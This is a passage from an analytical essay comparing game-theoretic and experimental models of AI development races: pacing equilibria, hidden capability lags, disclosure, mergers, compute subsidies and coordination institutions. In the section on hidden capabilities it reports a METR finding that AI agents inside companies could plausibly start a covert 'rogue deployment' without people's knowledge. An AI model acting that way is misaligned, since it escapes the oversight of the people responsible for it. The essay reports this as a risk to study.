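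On the multiplicative scale, the interaction is small. The externality doubles the risk and the contest multiplies it by 5.5, so the combined risk would be 66% if the two effects simply multiplied. The value of V at which developers stop shows no multiplicative interaction. The externality alone raises it from 0.25% to 0.75%, a factor of 3, the contest alone raises it to 2.75%, a factor of 11, and together they raise it by a factor of exactly 33. The factors multiply because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard it causes needs three times as large a safety benefit to offset any private gain from speed, including its gain in the contest.

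This explains why the contest appears to cause either most of the extra danger or less than half of it, depending on whether it is removed first or second. The risk is 69 points higher in a race than under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91% of the difference. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points, or 39% of the difference.

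The interaction effect is the difference between 63 and 27, or 36 points. It disappears when either force is removed, so the full 36 points are attributed to whichever is removed first. Averaging over the two orders gives each force half of the interaction, so the contest's share is 27 + 18 = 45 points, or 65%. Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention, but no policy would reduce the risk by 45 points. If a government could stop rewarding speed, the reduction would be 63 points if the hazard externality were still there, or 27 if it had already been removed.

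### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% risk from a race is an input to the model, so the model provides no evidence for it. Gan took that figure, the 18-month takeoff period and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. The example also gave a 40% risk if independent assessors estimated each company's danger and the government capped it. Gan instead applies the 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and uses it to set how quickly safety research makes AI safer. The AI Futures Project's figures are judgements, and Gan treats them as an illustrative scenario.

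The strength of the contest is not a measurement either. Gan first assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, then asks how strong the contest must be to make them do so:

κ × π = (8.25% − 0.75%) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3.75%

With π set at one half, κ has to be 0.075. The calculation shows that discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain such a fast race when delay is so valuable, but it doesn't show that companies gain that much from a lead. If κ were half as large and everything else stayed the same, developers would spend 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would race at the maximum speed and the risk would be 81%.

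Gan also recalculates the model for a full-speed risk of 25%. The contributions to the risk, in percentage points, follow from the shares that Gan reports:

| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither force | 6 | 4 |
| Added by the hazard externality alone | 6 | 7 |
| Added by the contest alone | 27 | 4 |
| Interaction effect | 36 | 10 |
| Risk with both forces | 75 | 25 |

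The interaction still makes up about half of the gap, but the hazard externality now contributes more than the contest. The contest's share of the gap is 69% if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average. Part of this change arises because the model is fitted to an assumed speed. A lower risk makes delay less valuable, so a weaker contest can produce that speed. By the formula above, κ falls to about 0.01, and a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.12. If a lead were worth as much as in the main scenario, developers would go faster than the assumed speed.

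No value of κ fits if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. The value of a month at 50% research is then less than 0.75%, so developers would exceed that speed even without a contest. This limit is serious because surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of only 5 to 10%. Gan replies that those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous such a takeoff would be.

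The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. At 50% research, a month of delay in a nine-month takeoff gains 11.0% through added knowledge but loses 6.4% through exposure, compared with 10.8% and 2.6% in the 18-month scenario. A developer whose rivals put 50% into research would then do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as possible. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, so the original fit fails for some of them. If κ stays at 0.075 instead, developers in a nine-month takeoff race at the maximum speed, and removing the contest first still closes about 91% of the gap.

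No contest could produce the assumed speed, either, if the 12-month pause left a risk above about 49% instead of 40%, or if more than about 79% of the full-speed hazard came from having dangerous models rather than from training stronger ones. In both cases, delay does less to make AI safer. If safety research taught nothing, V would be negative at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow development. The argument for delay therefore depends on the assumption that researchers use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. In the model, half of the normal rate of learning requires no computing power.

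The common rule is also an extreme benchmark, cutting capability research to 0.06% of computing power. It maximises the developers' earnings rather than the benefit to society, so it leaves out harm to other people, which would justify more caution, and the benefits customers lose by waiting, which would justify less. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research would be 7.7%, and the risk would still be 47%.

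Each developer in the model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so, or speed up again if the rival cheats.

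## When would rival developers slow down together without an enforcer?

Real developers can change speed at any time and react to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do the same. The firms care only about profit, and no government restrains them. Fudenberg and Koh study when the firms would choose pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. Several heads of American AI companies endorsed pacing in September 2026.

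### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each can see how capable the other's AI is. A racing firm adds one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

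Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate of disaster, or hazard, is λ (lambda), which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up, because its AI is already too capable.

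A firm's profit is proportional to

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, when the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides when to stop and wait. The leader may never stop if its lead is large or safety is too far behind.

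### Three levels of danger

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 8%, β is 4%, r is 10% and g is 0.5, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 4% a year. If both pace, profits grow by half as much. Pacing along the threshold is therefore worth

1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

times a firm's current annual profit, and racing from the threshold is worth 1 ÷ (0.06 + λ). The two are equal if λ is 2% a year.

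This calculation compares two joint outcomes, and no firm can choose a joint outcome by itself. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out separately when each strategy is an equilibrium:

| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 4% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 4% | Pacing only |

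If the hazard grows with distance, the analysis uses an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

The lower cutoff is the point at which a mutual race and mutual pacing are worth the same. A firm that races from the threshold can always get at least the value of a mutual race, because the danger depends on its own capability and a slower rival only increases its profits. Each firm will therefore break away if a mutual race is worth more than pacing. Above the cutoff, a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race too, which leaves both with less than they would have had by pacing.

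The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm at the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By pacing for a short time, the leader avoids a hazard of λ but gives up capability, which lowers all its later profits at a rate of (1 − g)α, or 4% for each year of pacing. If the hazard is above 4%, the leader does better by slowing down, even though the rival keeps racing. This applies only to a leader, because a firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down. The rival's capability then determines the danger.

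"Pacing only" means that pacing is an equilibrium but racing in every situation is not. It doesn't guarantee that firms will pace from every starting point.

### Why the middle region is a coordination failure

At a hazard of 3%, each firm gets 12.5 if both pace and 11.1 if both race, and both outcomes are equilibria. If each firm races because it expects the other to race, they are stuck in the worse equilibrium, which is a coordination failure in Cooper and John's strict sense. A firm cannot escape it by slowing down alone. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh with different parameters, a leader that paces while a rival keeps racing and catches up, and then races again, gets 0.3396 times its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

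The firms' ability to react is essential. If each firm had to choose one speed and keep it forever, the same numbers would give these payoffs to the firm choosing the row:

| Own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Race | 14.3 | 11.1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma at any hazard between 2% and 4%. Racing alone is worth 14.3 only if the rival never responds. When the rival can see a firm start racing and respond immediately, the gain disappears and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of racing forever after any breach can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms always prefer pacing to a mutual race.

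When the annual hazard is below 2%, both firms prefer racing, so there is no coordination failure. At a hazard of 1%, racing is worth 14.3 to each firm, even though the chance of disaster within 30 years is 26%.

Faster safety progress helps firms coordinate because they give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 2%, so pacing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 3%. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing may remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

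### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a breakaway immediately. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival.

A firm that starts racing in secret has L years before its rival can respond, and builds a lead of (1 − g) × L that the rival can never close if both then race. In the example with a hazard of 3%, their formula gives the value of breaking away as

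14.3 − 3.2 × e^(−0.07L)

With no lag, this value is 11.1, the same as in a mutual race. It rises with the lag and passes 12.5, the value of pacing, at about 8.2 years, so developers can keep pacing if the lag is shorter than that.

Eight years is much longer than any company is likely to hide a model, but the example's growth rates are also very slow for AI. If every yearly rate were ten times as high, the limit would be about ten months. The limit is also much shorter near the lower cutoff. At the original rates, lowering the hazard from 3% to 2.1% reduces it to less than eight months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

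Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR already has some of this access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without people's knowledge. This casts doubt on the assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment. If they are dangerous, racing in secret is less attractive to a firm, but its rival faces a danger it cannot see.

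In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. They also let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. In the version where both firms would already prefer a joint stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria if trust is intermediate. Only high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms unlikely. Learning sooner that a rival has stopped mostly helps, though it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

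### When waiting brings knowledge

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that each learn how to use a risky technology safely. Knowledge has three levels, and in every period each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state can use the technology at once, wait, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can use the technology without danger and is certain to succeed unless its rival wins first.

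The winner gets 0, the loser −e and both get −1 in a disaster. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, e is enmity, here always below 1. Consider two states that are level with each other, one step below the top, and suppose the rival waits. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e ÷ 2. Using the weaker version now settles the race with probability s, either by victory or by disaster, and otherwise leaves things as they were. A state therefore prefers waiting to using the weaker version if

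probability of disaster ≥ s × e ÷ 2

If s is 40% and e is 0.5, waiting is better when an attempt has at least a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If e falls to 0.2, a 4% chance is enough.

More dangerous technology can therefore lead to more restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead. Both states use the most powerful version available if doing so has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state can be willing to wait, and above 20% the leader can be too. A modest safety improvement that lowers the chance of disaster below one of these limits can increase the total danger.

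These results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so they assume that the states succeed in coordinating. In further calculations, Stafford and colleagues find a middle range in which each state avoids the riskier options only if it expects its rival to avoid them too.

A close race can be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and even the weaker technology works fairly well, the state that is behind takes risks, but becomes more careful if it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also stops and lets its rival catch up before joint pacing begins. A real leader might find that hard to accept, especially if it doubts that the rival will then hold back.

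### Promises and thresholds in the laboratory

Both models assume the players know how the danger works. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when people don't know where catastrophe begins. In the experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

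The students first made non-binding announcements of how much they would contribute, and then made their actual choices. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number would fall in a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked it afterwards.

Cheap chips alone cannot reach 150, so the students must decide whether to buy expensive ones. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Within the range, each one lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the range's width. A selfish player who expects the others to do their share should therefore buy an expensive chip only if the width is at most 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower than that, the students are in a coordination game, in which full contribution and no contribution are both equilibria. If it is wider, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

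| Chips needed | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the last three rows, the loss was certain for all but one group, which reduced its probability by 7%.

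Mengesha attributes such results to lower trust, but Barrett and Dannenberg argue that uncertainty changes the players' incentives. When uncertainty exceeds the dividing line, a selfish player would rather not pay for expensive chips, even if certain that everyone else will.

Talking helps in some coordination games. In one game from *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), a safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. A risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 80% sure that the partner would make it too. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling) reports that both players took the risk in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player could make a non-binding announcement of their choice, and 91% when both could. In games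 with an additional cooperative option, Cooper and colleagues found that announcements by both players did not always reduce coordination failures.

In an AI race, a developer that races earns more if its rival holds back, whereas a player who made the safe choice in the 800-point game had no reason to care what the partner did. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that players in games like the AI race learn nothing from each other's promises, because a player who intends to break the agreement also wants the other to keep it.

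Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this argument with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds against different partners. In the original game, announcements by both players raised the share of pairs that reached the better outcome from 2% to 70%. In a second version, where the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, announcements raised the share only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Players promised to take the risk about equally often in both games. When both had promised, players kept their promise in over 96% of choices in the original game but in fewer than half in the second version.

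However, Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, obtained much better results in Barcelona with similar payoffs. When one player could send a message before choosing, 86% of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 19% without messages. Messages had no clear effect when the sender had to choose before writing the message. They also didn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time but 90% of all choices were defections.

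Developers have made similar announcements. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By Aumann's argument, a developer that planned to keep racing could also gain by saying it would pause. The experiments suggest that such statements may still help if the companies are in an assurance game.

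The percentages don't apply to AI companies. The students were anonymous, knew the exact payoffs and could not respond if a partner broke a promise. The stakes were small, and the Magdeburg students received an extra €20 so that none of them could lose money overall. Developers know each other, can watch each other for years and can hire inspectors, which should make cooperation easier. But they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and a company's investors or managers may not share its leader's wish to slow down. The comparisons between games seem safer to apply to developers. Small changes in payoffs or uncertainty greatly changed how people behaved, even when they could make the same promises.

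### Two firms, one threshold and no outsiders

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know exactly where the threshold is, but AI developers do not. Pacing may still be possible despite this uncertainty, since it can also occur in the model when danger increases gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. But if developers disagree about where the danger begins, one may think a speed is safe when another considers it a breach.

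The model also has only two firms. With three, a leader that wanted to pace might have to wait for two rivals to catch up, and each firm would have to watch both of the others. Fudenberg and Koh do not work out how this would change the cutoffs.

No one in this model can speed up safety research, whereas the developers in Gan's model spend part of their computing power on it. A firm that could raise g would reduce what both it and its rival lose by pacing, so it might leave some of that work to the rival. Slowing down could also lower g if safety researchers need the newest models to make progress.

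Finally, in the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to other people. They also find cases in which both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so cooperation between developers does not guarantee safety.

The omission matters most when both firms prefer to race. At a hazard of 1% in the example, the two firms would race even if they trusted each other completely, because racing instead of pacing gains them a total of 3.6 years of one firm's current profit. If a disaster would cost everyone else a fixed amount, discounted at the same 10%, their expected loss from the race is 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%, of that amount. Leaving aside any benefits to customers, the race therefore does more harm than good if a disaster would cost other people more than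 about 39 times one firm's current annual profit.

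## Can reducing one AI risk raise another?

A safety measure can make each step of AI development less dangerous but do little to reduce total risk, because developers may respond by taking more steps or larger ones. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, training that makes a chatbot better behaved may give a company the confidence to release a more capable one. A remedy can also reduce one risk while increasing another, as when a merger reduces the pressure to race but leaves one company with enormous power.

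Risk compensation cancels a safeguard's whole benefit only if the response is large enough. Suppose a safeguard halves the small risk of each release. If the company then releases twice as many models, total risk stays about the same. If it releases three times as many, total risk rises by about half. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance, such reactions can occur without competition, but competition often makes them stronger.

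### More safety research

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. Gan also calculates what happens if a rule raises that share for all three developers but leaves them free to choose their speed:

| Compulsory safety share | Capability research in a race | Risk in a race | Risk with a common rule on speed as well |
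|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a 25% safety share, the model's formulas imply a risk of about 46% if developers kept capability research at 50%. But developers speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction.

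Developers speed up because delay has become less valuable. More productive safety research removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove. In the main scenario, the second effect is slightly stronger.

The reaction reverses if safety research starts out weak. When it is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, a month of delay never reduces the danger enough to be worthwhile for a developer, so all three race at maximum speed and the risk is 89%. Restoring the original productivity lowers the risk to 75%, and nearly half of that reduction comes from the developers slowing down.

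The jump to 75% research may be exaggerated. Research and safety together use all the computing power, leaving none for customers, whose payments the model does not include. A company that needs revenue could not speed up so much.

Total risk falls in every case where Gan models an increase in safety effort. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a modest safety improvement can increase the danger, because it may be enough to persuade a state that had been holding back to go ahead. Gan's model has no such threshold between holding back and going ahead, because its developers adjust their speed gradually.

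### Knowing how far rivals have got

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. They call this "the curse of too much information". Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two developers, where μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting safety, and e is enmity:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
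|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A developer that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise. A developer that takes risks therefore wins only when both are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind. In the last row of the table, both developers are weak enough to take risks 25% of the time, but they are close enough for the leader to cut safety 44% of the time.

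In that model, the developer with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Each extra unit of performance multiplies a state's odds of winning by eᵐ, where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that abandons all precautions gains exactly one unit of performance.

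Publishing capabilities can then either reduce or increase the risk. If states discover that they are far apart, the one behind sees little point in cutting safety and the leader can be careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6, the value at which abandoning all precautions multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 400.

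That would be an extremely decisive race. In Gan's fitted contest, where each year of lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5, a developer would have to gain almost seven years by skipping safety to get the same advantage. Gan's figure is not a measurement and the two models differ, but the comparison suggests disclosure is more likely to help than Armstrong's model implies.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases:

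| | Small gap | Large gap, real or imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Secret capabilities | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. In the space race, however, information sped up the competition. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government gave priority to speed and launched its own satellite four months later.

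These cases make the mechanism believable, but they are too few to test it. They also have other explanations. Countries without nuclear weapons may stay out of a race because they fear penalties or want civilian technology, not only because they know how far behind they are.

A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. Disclosure may therefore help early in a race and do harm near the end. Tan similarly concludes that verification slows the race during development but adds instability in its final stage.

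None of this accounts for developers who watch each other and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have to see each other's progress so that they can punish any firm that breaks away.

Rivals' knowledge of each other's conduct may matter as much as their knowledge of capabilities. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but raised their own chance of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

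Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of the opponent's behaviour in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their planned hypotheses. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not model competition that endangers others. Still, it suggests that evidence of a rival's caution could lead competitors to take fewer risks, even where news of the rival's progress would not.

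### Publishing every finding

Rivals can't get ahead of each other if they can use each other's findings, not just see them. In the ideal form of what Gan calls open source, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately and all of them build on the same frontier. A developer that does more research then brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so its chance of winning doesn't change. It can arrive a month earlier only if everyone else does too, so it also takes into account all the danger that this adds.

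Open publication therefore removes both the contest and the hazard externality. Developers slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

Publication would be less effective in practice. If developers publish with a six-month lag, for example, one developer can be six months ahead of its rivals. In Gan's contest, that lead would raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 44%, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Developers can also keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use the published findings without publishing their own.

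Gan interprets catastrophe in the model as caused by AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The model includes no one who would use a published finding to attack someone. In reality, the openness that slows a race could also help criminals, and basic fine-tuning has already removed the safeguards from openly available models. Publishing only safety findings would avoid much of this danger, but it would not end the race.

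### Merging developers

A merger removes rivalry without sharing findings with outsiders. In Gan's main scenario, going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. With one developer, the formula for the stopping point becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule, and the risk falls to 6%.

However, if recklessness is greatest with exactly two competitors, as in the model by Polborn (2025), the first merger, from three developers to two, would increase the danger, and only a second merger, into one, would remove it. Armstrong and colleagues generally favour mergers. They think splitting up a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

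Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some environments. Dziuda, one of the three, told UChicago Harris that governments could combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The order matters because, in their model, extra resources make AGI more dangerous in a crowded industry and safer in a concentrated one. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety first, because it could encourage private developers to be more careful. But if political pressure turned the project into another competitor, it could make the race worse.

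None of these calculations includes the danger of concentrated power, which experts in the MIT survey placed among the five risks with the greatest expected severity. A single developer would also supply the same model to more banks, hospitals and government offices, so one fault could affect all of them at once.

The case for a merger also weakens if the race is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes. In the 25% scenario, merging three developers into one lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario, but the single developer is equally powerful in both.

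### Cheaper computing power

A government that wants safer AI might subsidise computing power, so that developers can afford more safety research, or make it more expensive, so that they slow down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that either policy can backfire. Their developers divide computing power between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

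s = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

Here s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and A and B are constants.

If a developer multiplies the computing power it uses for safety research and for performance by c, then s, its odds of avoiding disaster, changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and cheaper chips let it double both uses. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91%. If θ is 2, it falls to about 86%, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety research removes it. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive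 computing power increases safety if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β.

Subsidizing only one developer can reduce safety if the subsidy is small and increase it if the subsidy is very large. The developer uses a small subsidy mostly to improve performance. A very large one leaves the rival practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can focus on safety. This result assumes that performance is valuable only for winning the race. A company that also earned more from a better model would have less reason to focus on safety. Such a large subsidy would also create a near-monopoly, with the same danger of concentrated power as a merger.

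Subsidising the most careful developer reduces the risk of disaster if that developer believes safety is hard to achieve, its rival is far more complacent, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival is only slightly more complacent, the subsidy often raises the risk. When the developers differ instead in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often safer to subsidise the one that would lose less. The subsidy gives that developer an advantage in the race, so it has less need to cut safety, and its more cautious rival won't cut much in response.

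Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also lack a good estimate of θ. They cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they grow, but this is weak evidence about controlling AI that is more capable than people.

### When security patches cause outages

Using AI to improve software security can reduce one risk while raising another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how AI tools find software flaws and organisations hurry to fix them before hackers can exploit them. Rushed fixes can themselves cause failures. AI recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the urgent updates that followed led to some limited outages and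 delays.

One of these may have been at the US National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI was not responsible for its outage. The example therefore rests on the PHP updates and Clayton's account, and not on the whole series of failures. (Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

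Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open to attack for longer. Hackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, so an organisation that delays may be in more danger than before the patch came out. Suppose, for illustration, that an outage does 5 units of damage and a successful attack does 100. An untested patch has a 10% chance of causing an outage, and five days of testing reduce that to 2%. Testing therefore reduces the expected damage from outages by 0.4 units, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is below about 0.08% a day.

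AI raises that daily chance by making attackers faster. A sensible organisation would then test less and suffer more outages, but its total expected loss would be lower than if it had kept testing as much as before. A rise in outages alone therefore does not show that testing less is a mistake.

### Judging a remedy by total risk

The same comparison works for remedies to the AI race. An analyst estimates the risk without the remedy, then the risk after developers, governments and attackers have responded to the remedy, including any other danger it would increase. Both estimates have to cover the same kinds of harm.

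Take open publication in Gan's 25% scenario. If it worked perfectly, it would lower the risk from 25% to about 4%. Suppose that it also created a separate probability M of an equally bad catastrophe through misuse. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.96 × (1 − M)

This is below 25% as long as M is less than about 22%. In the 75% scenario, M could be as high as 73%. But slower development also gives people more time to misuse AI. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period would last about 48 months in the 25% scenario and 69 months in the 75% scenario, instead of 18, and M has to include misuse throughout that period.

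No similar formula exists for concentrated power, which is hard to express as a probability of catastrophe. An analyst can still ask how large a reduction in catastrophic risk would justify giving one company control of the most capable AI. People will answer differently, but answering makes the trade-off explicit.

Another check is to list what each model leaves out and ask whether the proposed remedy would make any of those factors worse. Jensen and colleagues vary the price of computing power but keep the set of developers fixed, so a subsidy in their model cannot attract new competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows, so no state in their model can bluff or spy. Bluffing made the missile race worse, and a disclosure rule with no way to check claims could encourage more of it.

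## Which institutions does the coordination-failure argument support?

AI developers' safety policies mostly aim to prevent disasters. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that developers and governments also need standing institutions for responding together when prevention fails. The argument combines two problems, trust and free riding, and an institution that solves one may do little about the other.

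### From imperfect prevention to standing institutions

Mengesha doesn't number the steps of the argument, but there are roughly six:

1. Prevention will sometimes fail.
2. A good response then requires many organisations, and none of them has authority over all the others.
3. These organisations respond better if they have worked out beforehand who will do what.
4. Preparation benefits almost everyone, but its costs fall on the few who pay for standby capacity, slow their development or limit their releases.
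5. Each organisation therefore prepares less than would be best for all of them together.
6. Correcting this requires standing institutions.

The first step is hard to dispute. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts to cause serious harm, and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the best investment against existential risk, but argues that extra effort may now achieve more if it goes into preparing a response.

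The last step of the argument is the weakest. If organisations prepare too little, a government could tax them and fund the preparation directly, fine those that do nothing, or publish everyone's plans. These are very different institutions, and the first five steps give no reason to prefer one over the others.

### A registry of emergency plans
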